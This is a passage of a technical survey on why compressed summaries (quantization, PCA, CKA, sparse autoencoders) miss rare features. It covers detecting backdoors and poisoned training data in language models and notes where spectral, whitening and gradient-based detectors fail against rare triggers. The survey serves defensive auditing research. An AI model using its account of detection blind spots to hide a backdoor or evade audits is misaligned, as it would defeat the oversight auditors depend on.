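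If the query is another member of the group, the contribution from the shared direction falls from 909 to about 31. The other coordinates, if their signs are unrelated, add random noise of about 45, so the match is no longer visible. Ordinary examples also get a sign in the shared coordinate, even if their true component is almost zero. About half of them get the same sign as the rare group, so that coordinate can't distinguish them from the group's members.

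Mixing the 2,048 coordinates at random before taking signs would largely prevent this, because it spreads the large component over all of them. The score between two members would then be about 580, with noise of about 50. The variant of EOGP that replaces PCA with a random projection mixes coordinates in this way, so it may be safer for rare groups even though PCA gives a lower average error.

### When rounding brings back forgotten knowledge

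Quantizing a model rounds its weights, which changes the model under study and can undo small changes from earlier training. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular data. In one test in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), a model retained 13% of its original knowledge of a set of books after unlearning. Quantizing the unlearned model raised this to about 89%.

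Unlearning methods try to leave the rest of the model intact, so they tend to make small changes across all the weights. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that at 4 bits, most of these changes are too small to move a weight to a different level, so the rounded weight is the same as in the original model. Rounding to 8 bits is often fine enough to preserve them. An analyst who has only 4-bit copies of a model from before and after fine-tuning may likewise see no difference in most weights.

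However, rounding preserves small changes on average while adding noise to them. In the earlier example, 7% of the weights move by a full step of 0.14, so the average change over many weights is still 0.01. But the difference between the two rounded models is almost four times as long as the original change, and most of it is noise. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the failure to sensitivity to noise. It finds that forgetting depends on directions specific to the forgotten data in which the loss curves sharply, so small errors have large effects.

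Some unlearning methods hold up better under 4-bit quantization. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger changes in a few layers of Llama-3.2-1B, so more of the edited weights end up at a different 4-bit level. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also held up fairly well. After quantization, the model's score for reciting forgotten news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8, although its score for knowing their content rose from 19.4 to 28.8. For books, neither score increased.

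### Which features survive rounding

Researchers often interpret a full-precision model and then assume that their findings hold for its quantized copy. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested this assumption on the open language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan ran the same text through each model before and after rounding its weights, and used the same sparse autoencoder to extract features from one layer's activations. Duan classified a feature as surviving if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9, degraded if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was lower.

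| Gemma-2-2B | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits (INT7), perplexity improved even though 18.7% of active features had degraded. The improvement may not generalise, because Gemma's perplexity before rounding was 459, or 46 when Duan gave it more context, both unusually high for such a model. Feature survival also varied widely by layer. In Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 62% of features survived in the main layer tested, but almost all survived two layers earlier, perhaps because less rounding error had accumulated by then.

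A feature's peak activation in the full-precision model was the best single predictor of its survival. At 6 bits, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Once Duan controlled for activation strength, rarer features survived at least as well as common ones, and perhaps better. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, affected mostly the same features as rounding.

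A simple model shows why rarity might not matter here. Suppose a feature has strength a on a share p of tokens and is zero elsewhere, and rounding adds noise of size s only where the feature is active. For small p, the correlation between the two versions is about

a / √(a² + s²).

The share p cancels because it scales the signal and the noise equally. A feature survives if it is a little more than twice as strong as the noise, however rare it is.

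But Duan counted only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which excluded 56% of Gemma's dictionary. A feature for a rare trigger would almost certainly fall below that cutoff. False activations are also a bigger problem for very rare features. If a feature should activate on one token in a million and rounding makes it activate wrongly on one in 100,000, about 91% of its activations are false.

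### Rare words and average scores

Perplexity is computed from the average loss over tokens, so damage to rare tokens barely changes it. If rounding increased the loss by 5 on 0.01% of tokens, a drastic change for those tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.0005 and perplexity by 0.05%.

Hooker and colleagues reported a similar problem in image classifiers in 2019 and 2020. Pruned and quantized classifiers had about the same overall accuracy as the originals but behaved very differently on a small set of underrepresented examples.

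*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, October 2026) looked for the same effect in language models. It tested 27 models with 350 million to 14 billion parameters, each in several quantized versions that anyone can download. For each of 429 rare English words, a model had to write sentences containing the word and, separately, define it.

At about 2.6 bits per weight (about 3 for the smallest model, which had no 2.6-bit version), definition accuracy fell by 20% to 67% in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Most could still use the words in sentences. Granite-4.0-H-1B included the requested word almost as often as before, but its definition accuracy fell by 44%. The compressed model wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe", though at full precision it had correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song.

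Most models above 3 billion parameters lost less than 15% of their accuracy on definitions. Exceptions included three models between 3 and 4 billion parameters that stopped producing usable output. At about 4 bits, the standard version was safe for almost every model with at least 1 billion parameters.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the losses. LFM2.5-1.2B lost 49% of its accuracy on rare words and 8% on common ones, and the 8% drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Within the rare set, Granite lost 57% of the definitions it had known for the rarest third of words and 37% for the least rare third. However, Singh and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wu and colleagues that found the opposite pattern for facts in models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, where performance fell more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones.

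The rare-word results seem to conflict with Duan's finding that rare features are not especially fragile. Singh and colleagues suggest that a definition depends on combining many features, so it can fail even if each is only slightly degraded. The studies also cover very different frequencies. Duan's features were active on at least one token in 1,000, while the median word in the rare set occurs about once in 4.6 million words.

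Perplexity was a poor guide to how much accuracy a model lost to quantization. At about 2.6 bits, perplexity rose by 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 48% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, but Qwen lost only 4% of its accuracy on definitions, while Granite lost 44%. The loss also depended on who provided the quantized file. Two providers' versions of Llama-3.2-1B had identical perplexity at full precision, but after quantization one lost 61% of its accuracy on definitions and the other lost 44%.

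Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Singh and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues' tests of 50 quantized models, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Because a full-precision model and its quantized copy can differ in harmful behaviour, auditors should examine the version that people will use.

### Damage that does not reach the output

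A behavioural test can miss damage inside a model because other components compensate for it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026), using unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if John and Mary are out shopping and John hands over a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. A small set of attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, retrieves the name and raises its score. Other heads normally lower that score, but they lower it less when the retrieval heads are damaged.

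Gupta and colleagues rounded only the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits. They then compared the drop in those heads' direct contribution to the answer with the drop in the model's final preference for the right name. In the Pythia family, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% at 410 million parameters to 91% at 12 billion, though not steadily. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million to 98% at 6.7 billion.

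This is consistent with the finding that larger models keep more rare definitions. Gupta and colleagues adjusted the number of rounded heads to cause similar damage in each model, whereas Singh and colleagues measured the full effect of rounding whole models. A larger model can suffer less damage overall and still compensate for a smaller share of it. In two of the mid-sized Pythia models, for instance, 4-bit rounding never caused the intended amount of damage.

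The evidence comes from a single type of sentence, and the rounding left the compensating heads unchanged, though rounding a whole model could damage them too. Still, the damage inside a model can be much larger than the damage to its output. When Gupta and colleagues rounded ten heads of the 410-million-parameter model using deliberately poor rounding levels, the heads' contribution fell by 1.70 units on the model's scoring scale, but the final score fell by only 0.54.

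## Compressed summaries of activations

A model produces far more activations than anyone can read, so researchers summarise them first. They project the activations onto a few strong directions, reduce the comparison of two models to a single score, or rewrite each activation vector with a sparse autoencoder. These methods all reward average accuracy, so a feature that is present on a share p of inputs with strength a counts for about p·a², or the square of that in some similarity scores.

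### Simplified models that fail on new data

To understand one part of a model, researchers often project its activations onto a few principal components and interpret the result. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this practice by putting the simplified activations back into the model and comparing its predictions with the original model's.

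Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets that were at least 10 positions away from their opening ones. A transformer finds the opening bracket using attention, which compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens. The researchers ran 1,000 training sequences through each model, computed the singular value decomposition of the second layer's keys and queries, and kept only the directions with the largest singular values.

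With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose nesting patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Replacing each key and query with the centre of its nearest cluster produced a similar gap. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original did well. The simplified vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions.

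The gap also appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues reduced the keys and queries of one attention head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16, and looked only at characters that the original model predicted correctly. The worst result came from simplifying a head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. The simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not been trained on. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

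A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced each token to attend to only one earlier token, the simplified bracket model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets.

They suggest two explanations for the lost accuracy. The sample used to choose the directions may have lacked the relevant feature, or contained it too weakly. Adding unfamiliar examples to the sample could fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. An analyst who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't add the right examples, and a simplified model that has lost the backdoor would still pass every test on ordinary text.

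### Equally useful features with unequal variance

A feature can be weak in the activations even if the model uses it as much as any other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using a small network that had to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network output both perfectly on new data.

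Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that an easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while a hard feature with the same role explained only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Training networks on additional easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

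The network used the weak direction to answer about the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse that answer on every input by adding or subtracting the direction, without affecting the network's answers about the easy feature. Reversing the hard-feature answer took a smaller change than reversing the easy-feature answer.

Part of the difference arose because features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Training the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. A model can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

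In another experiment, one easy and one hard feature were present in 50% of the training examples, and a second feature of each kind was present in 10%. The networks again learned all four, but the rarer features explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty. Part of this gap follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that shifts the activations by an amount a on a share p of inputs has a variance of p(1 − p)a², which is 0.25a² at 50% and 0.09a² at 10%, so the common feature would have 2.8 times the variance even if both shifted the activations equally. According to Lampinen and colleagues, the gap also arises because common features get more updates during training and so are learned earlier.

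The bias towards easy features is not universal. In some image classifiers, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance in activations than its colour did, although colour was easier to learn. With or without this bias, variance is an unreliable guide to a feature's importance.

### Similarity scores and weak components

Researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how two models, or two versions of one model, represent the same inputs. They run the inputs through both and subtract each model's average activation from its activations. Linear CKA then takes the inner product between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives one table per model, and measures the cosine between the two tables. A score of 1 means the tables are identical up to scale.

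In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) checked whether CKA responds to changes that matter. They deleted principal components from the last-layer activations of BERT, a language model from Google, starting with the weakest. After each deletion, they measured how well a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews from what remained. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points.

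The table compares CKA with two alternatives. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one from each model, whose activations are highly correlated. Accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Accuracy at that point |
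|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA detected the loss earliest but was a poor measure in other ways. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two differently initialised copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. Procrustes was the best compromise.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived why CKA reacts so late. If random noise replaces one component with variance σ, CKA falls by approximately

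σ² / (sum of all squared variances).

Normalized Bures similarity, a close relative of CKA, falls by σ divided by the sum of all variances, without the squares that CKA uses. In the running example, a common feature has a variance of 5 and a rare one has a variance of 0.01. Replacing the rare feature with noise lowers CKA by 0.000004 and normalized Bures similarity by 0.002. It lowers the Procrustes score that Cloos and colleagues use by 0.04, because that score is a rescaled arccosine of the Bures score, which makes it more sensitive near 1.

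*Geometric Stability* (2026) tested CKA on artificial data whose components became steadily weaker. Removing only the strongest component reduced CKA from 1.00 to 0.27. That component held about 61% of the variance but 92% of the sum of squared variances. Based on the squared variances, keeping only that component would leave CKA at about 0.96.

Some researchers see insensitivity to weak components as an advantage. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) argues that a good measure should react to the loss of high-variance components but not low-variance ones. The paper repeated the deletion test on an image classifier and found that CKA registered a change only after 99% of the components were gone, compared with about 90% for the paper's own measure. Ignoring weak components is sensible if they contain only noise, but in BERT, deleting the weakest 55% reduced accuracy by five percentage points.

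A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that two systems contain the same information. Cloos and colleagues adjusted random numbers until their similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains was almost perfect. In one of five datasets, a classifier read the details of the monkeys' task less accurately from the adjusted numbers than from the recordings, even at a CKA close to 1.

A low CKA score does not prove that two representations differ. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that rescaling or duplicating features changes CKA even when the underlying information stays the same.

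Representational similarity analysis, which compares models by the distances between inputs in each one, has related problems. Lampinen and colleagues used it on networks trained to compute an easy feature, a hard feature or both. The networks that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. An analyst who compared a backdoored model with a clean one this way could conclude that they were nearly the same.

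### How a sparse autoencoder fills its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has more dictionary entries than the activations have dimensions, so it doesn't need to discard weak directions as PCA does. But its dictionary is still limited, and training determines which features get an entry.

A common training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of β times the sum of the feature activations, averaged over tokens. Without an entry, a feature with a direction of its own adds p·a² to the loss. With one, the best activation is a − β/2, slightly too low because the penalty makes full strength too expensive. The entry then reduces the average loss by

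p(a − β/2)².

With β = 1, an entry for the common feature in the running example saves 0.2 × 4.5² = 4.05, and one for the rare feature saves 0.0001 × 9.5² = 0.009. Both are worth including if there is room, but the common feature takes priority. Among equally strong features, a limited dictionary saves the most by including the most frequent ones.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) measured this effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, then checked which of 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) had their own feature. Names that were frequent in the training data usually had one, and rare names usually didn't.

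A name had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries in the dictionary. An entry counted as live if it activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the largest dictionary was dead, leaving about 12 million live entries, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By extrapolation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need around a billion live entries.

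The triggers that Souly and colleagues planted were about that rare. In their largest model's training data, the trigger phrase appeared roughly once per billion tokens. The gibberish that followed it was much more common, at about one token in 620,000, so a dictionary would be more likely to have an entry for the behaviour than for its trigger.

The threshold is only a rough guide. The dictionary's training data closely resembled Sonnet's own, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the first or the second mattered. A concept without its own feature may also be represented by a combination of others, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but it is then harder to find. Sonnet could name every London borough, but only about 60% had a feature in the largest dictionary.

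Some of the new entries in a larger dictionary divide concepts that a smaller one already covered. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

### Newer evidence on rare features

Rare features can be missing because training was too short, even if the dictionary has room for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calculates how long ordinary gradient descent takes when the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α. With K features, the slowest direction needs at least K^α times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. For 16,384 features and α = 1, that is at least 16,384 times as long.

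The paper rescales each update so that a feature's frequency cancels out, much as an inverse curvature matrix cancels a group's rarity in an influence score. It reports that this method learns rare features better. One test used artificial data with 16,384 known features and a dictionary of the same size, so a lack of entries could not explain any missed features.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of bird photographs, the autoencoder did not learn an entry for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had. None of the four images retrieved with the closest-matching entry showed purple underparts. A match also does not prove that a feature exists. In the same study, untrained autoencoders matched the labelled concepts better as their dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 entries, simply because there were more entries to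 choose from.

Rare features that do get an entry may be no less reliable than common ones. *C²R* (2026) studied absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one covers that case. For example, a feature for words starting with S might stay inactive on a word that has its own entry. Across 26 features for letters in Gemma-2-2B, absorption did not fall with frequency and, if anything, rose slightly. It was below 0.1 for Q, J and X. However, the autoencoder was trained with a method designed to reduce absorption, and even Q is far more common than a concept that appears once in millions of tokens.

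### What remains in the reconstruction error

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is the difference between the original activation vector and the rebuilt one, and it contains whatever the autoencoder fails to represent. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error for about 247,000 tokens from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

The error is partly predictable from the original activations, which suggests it isn't just random noise. A linear regression on the activations explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. Predicting only the error's squared length worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance. Larger dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

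Engels and colleagues argue that the predictable part of the error contains features the dictionary has not yet learned, since it shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a fixed level of sparsity. New autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed their input less well and found less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. But when the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model, both parts raised its prediction loss in proportion to their size. A larger dictionary may therefore never recover everything the model uses.

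The regression also minimises average error, so a feature that appears on one token in a million would hardly affect the fit. The feature's contribution could end up in the unpredictable part even if the feature has its own simple direction.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, train several autoencoders in sequence, each on the error left by the previous ones, and add up their reconstructions. The first should account for most of the strong, common features, leaving later ones more room for the rest. The researchers also average the reconstructions of autoencoders that start from different random weights, because each finds a somewhat different set of features. On three language models, ensembles reconstructed activations better on average than a single autoencoder with the same total number of entries, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular rare feature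 has an entry.

### Training for rare concepts

Choosing different training data changes p itself. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) took an autoencoder trained on general web text and continued training it on text about a single subject. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of example text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from the general collection. If a concept appears once in a million tokens overall, but only in the 1% of documents about physics, training only on those documents makes it 100 times more common.

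The specialised autoencoder had features for more of the rare words in physics papers than one that continued training on the whole collection. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by matching words, especially on physics text written in a different style.

They also tried a loss that pays more attention to badly reconstructed examples. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N and a setting t above zero, it is

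(1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N))/N].

Suppose that 9,999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 20. The ordinary average is 1.002, so the one example barely affects it. With t = 1, the new loss is 10.8, and training focuses almost entirely on that example. The drawback is that an unusual example gets this priority even if it is corrupted or meaningless. Muhamed and colleagues found that this version detected more concepts but gave less precise control over them.

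A practical test used autoencoders to remove gender information from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Worst-group accuracy was 12.5% higher with the specialised autoencoders than with general ones. The test used the ordinary loss, so this gain came from the choice of data. The result is weak evidence about rare concepts, since gender is common in biographies. The method also requires the analyst to know which subject to look at, and someone searching for an unknown backdoor may not know that.

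### The case for discovering unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in tests where the researcher names the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two large evaluations in *Position*, a paper that defends the use of these autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using autoencoder features did no better on 113 tasks than classifiers using the original activations. Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 concepts and found that several simple methods did better than an autoencoder. Peng and colleagues attribute these results to the fact that a reconstruction contains less information than the activations it came from.

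They argue that autoencoders are still useful because the simple methods need someone to supply the concept. A classifier can learn to detect mentions of dogs from labelled examples, but someone must first decide to look for dogs. An autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without labels, and the analyst can check which of them predict an outcome. Researchers have used such lists to find out what makes people click on headlines and which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or plans a rhyme.

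An auditor usually doesn't know what has gone wrong in a model, and an autoencoder can list the model's concepts without being told what to look for. But the list includes only the concepts that fit in the autoencoder's dictionary, which may leave out rare ones. Autoencoders are therefore best suited to finding concepts that are unknown but reasonably frequent, and a list with nothing suspicious on it is poor evidence that the model has no rare trigger.

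### Looking for anomalies in weak directions

Some anomaly detection methods search the directions that PCA would discard, because ordinary inputs vary so little there that even a modest deviation is unusual.

The experiments above give some evidence that these weak directions carry signal. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the strongest components instead of the weakest, the hard feature survived better than the easy one. The bracket models needed more than four directions to handle unfamiliar patterns, and BERT's weaker components helped classify reviews. However, Cloos and colleagues found that removing the weakest components from one set of monkey recordings made the task slightly easier to read, so those components were mostly noise for that purpose. All of these experiments tested whether weak directions help with a known task, not whether unusual inputs stand out in them.

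The classic method is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician who introduced it in 1936. For an activation vector x, its square is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. This is the calculation for undamped self-influence with centred activations in place of gradients, so in the running example a common member's component again adds 5 and a rare member's adds 10,000.

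If the activations have 4,096 dimensions and follow a normal distribution, ordinary inputs have a squared distance of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An extra 10,000 is more than 100 standard deviations, so it is easy to detect. Real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the analyst needs to set the threshold using ordinary inputs that were not used to estimate Σ.

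Residual-subspace methods avoid dividing by small variances. They remove the strongest principal components and score each input by the squared length of what remains. In the running example, before noise, removing the common direction gives a common member a score of 0 and a rare one a score of 100. If noise is equally strong in all the remaining directions, this score ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance computed in those directions. Otherwise, the Mahalanobis distance can do better, but only with enough data to estimate the small variances accurately.

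An autoencoder's reconstruction error is also a residual. The size of that error is largely predictable from ordinary activations, so a large error alone is not very informative. An error much larger than predicted would be a better warning sign.

Both methods work best if the data used to fit them contain no anomalies. As with self-influence, an anomalous group that makes up a share p of those data can add only about 1/p to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the group makes up 1% of the data, that is about 100, barely more than the normal variation of 90 between ordinary inputs. A residual method can fail more abruptly, because a group that is common enough gets its own principal component, which the method then removes along with the ordinary variation.

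## Finding backdoors and small influential groups of training data

An auditor who suspects poisoned training data can compare the examples with one another, or start from the unwanted behaviour and trace it back to the examples that caused it. Both approaches usually use compressed activations or gradients. When they miss a small group of poisoned examples, the cause may be compression or the similarity between poisoned and clean examples, and few experiments separate the two.

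### Poisoned examples along the top principal direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed using a single principal component to find poisoned images. In their experiments, the poisoned images carried a small mark and a false label. The analyst trains a network on all the data, collects a late layer's activations for the images with one label, subtracts their average and finds the direction in which they vary most. Each image's outlier score is the squared component of its centered activations along that direction. The analyst then removes the highest-scoring images and retrains.

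Training makes the mark easier to find because a network's later layers amplify whatever helps to predict the label, including the mark. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poisoned images from raw pixels. The choice of direction also matters, since a random direction did not separate poisoned images from clean ones well. Neither did the length of the activation vectors.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, Δ the difference between the average poisoned and clean activations, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If

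|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then a threshold along the top direction separates the groups, with less than a share ε of each on the wrong side.

This is easy to check when ε is small. The distance between the two averages adds about ε|Δ|², or 6σ², to the variance along Δ, while no direction perpendicular to Δ has a variance above σ². The top direction therefore lies close to Δ, and along it the averages are at least 2.2σ/√ε apart. A threshold halfway between them is at least 1.1σ/√ε from each. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most about 0.8ε of either group is on the wrong side of it.

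| Poisoned share ε | Shift that guarantees separation | Shift at which the poison adds σ² to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ | 4.6σ |
| 1% | 24σ | 10σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ | 100σ |

Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 6, so a smaller shift may be enough on real data, but the required shift would still be proportional to 1/√ε. As before, the poison contributes p·a² to the variance, and this must exceed the strongest ordinary variation for the poison to determine the top direction.

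In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, 250 poisoned images were enough to make the network misclassify about 90% of marked test images. Adding mislabelled planes to the bird images raised the largest singular value of the activations from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. Removing the highest-scoring images often eliminated all the poisoned ones. After retraining, the network misclassified marked images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's.

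The 250 images were 5% of one label's examples but only 0.5% of the whole training set, so sorting by label made the poison ten times more concentrated. Pretraining text has no labels to sort by. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model were 0.00016% of its training tokens, and at that share the guarantee would require a shift of more than 1,900σ. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it tested on models that process computer code had a 100% success rate, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

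### What whitening adds

The top direction can also come from ordinary variation. Suppose that clean activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along every other, and that 5% of the examples are poisoned, which shifts their activations by 15 along one of the low-variance directions. The poison raises the variance along that direction to only 11.7, so the spectral method still picks the direction with variance 100.

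SPECTRE, a 2021 defence by Hayase and colleagues, first whitens the activations using a robust estimate of their covariance. This estimate limits the effect of outliers, so it approximates the covariance of the clean examples even when the clean examples haven't been identified.

| Variance along each direction | Strongest clean direction | Poison's direction | Any other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
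| Before whitening | 100 | 11.7 | 1 |
| Whitened with the clean covariance | 1 | 11.7 | 1 |
| Whitened with the covariance of all examples | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows why the robust estimate is necessary. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that after ordinary whitening all directions have equal variance, so PCA finds the poison's direction only by chance. The paper also constructs a case in which filtering without whitening raises the share of poisoned examples, because they sit near the centre along the top direction and the filter removes clean examples instead.

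Even perfect whitening doesn't help much with a very rare group. If 0.01% of the examples are poisoned, the same shift of 15 adds only 0.02 to a variance of 1. With a million examples and 4,096 activations each, the added variance must exceed about 0.06 for PCA to distinguish the direction from sampling noise.

The analyst could instead score each example by its squared Mahalanobis distance. The poison adds 225 to this score, but clean examples' scores have a standard deviation of about 90, so roughly 6,400 of the million clean examples would score higher than a typical poisoned one. If the analyst knew the poison's direction, each poisoned example would stand out by 15 standard deviations along it, so most of the difficulty is in finding that direction.

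### Scoring each example by its own gradient

One way to avoid the dependence on the poisoned share is to score every example separately. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, do this for fine-tuning data. They take an example's gradient for the model's final layer, which turns activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and keep the first eighth of its rows and columns. They then compute the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum to get shares q₁ to q₁₆. The example's score is the normalised entropy

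−(q₁ log q₁ + … + q₁₆ log q₁₆) / log 16.

The measure is 0 if one pattern makes up the whole gradient and 1 if 16 patterns are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has a more varied gradient because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from it.

GradSentry was tested on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of backdoor and 10% of the examples poisoned. It found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and backdoor, and none of the backdoors worked after filtering. It also found every poisoned example when the poisoned share of the data ranged from 1% to 90%, whereas two methods that cluster similar examples did badly when more than half of the data was poisoned.

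However, GradSentry also removed clean examples. On the WebQA dataset, they made up roughly 45% of what it removed, which means it wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean data. At that rate, a dataset of a million examples with a rare group of 100 would produce about 90,000 false alarms. The method worked much better on FreebaseQA, where the rate would give about 450. Although the score does not depend on how rare the poison is, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged examples when the poison is rarer.

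Answer length may also explain the high recall. The final layer's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, so if training computes the loss only on the answer, the number of nonzero singular values can't exceed the number of tokens in the answer. This limits entropy to 0.25 for a two-token answer and 0.90 for a twelve-token answer. The clean answers in these datasets are typically short, and all four attacks added the same phrase of several words to the answer. The main experiments therefore can't show how well entropy would detect a backdoor that leaves the answer's length unchanged.

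GradSentry also shows that the right compression depends on the purpose. The rank-1 sketches that LoRIF stores are useful for comparing examples, but they have a single nonzero singular value, so the entropy that GradSentry relies on would be zero for every example.

### Tracing a backdoor from its behaviour

Someone who has already seen the unwanted behaviour can use it as a query to search the training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 instructions, 250 of which (5%) contained a trigger and had an insulting response. The trigger then worked on more than 99% of test prompts. For each triggered prompt, they ranked the training examples and counted how many of the top ten were poisoned.

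They compared several gradient methods. TracIn adds up the inner products of gradients at different points in training. LESS uses the cosine between gradients after projecting them to 8,192 numbers, and adjusts the training gradients as a common training algorithm does. Their own method, RepT, joins the activation vector at the last token of the prompt to the gradient with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, and compares the combined vectors by cosine.

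The table shows the range over the three models and the results of two other tests. One test used 5,000 examples, of which 250 were openly harmful. The other used 1,000 examples, of which 100 wrongly gave sodium as the answer to questions about silver.

| Poisoned share of the top ten | Backdoor | Openly harmful examples | False facts about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 5% | 10% |
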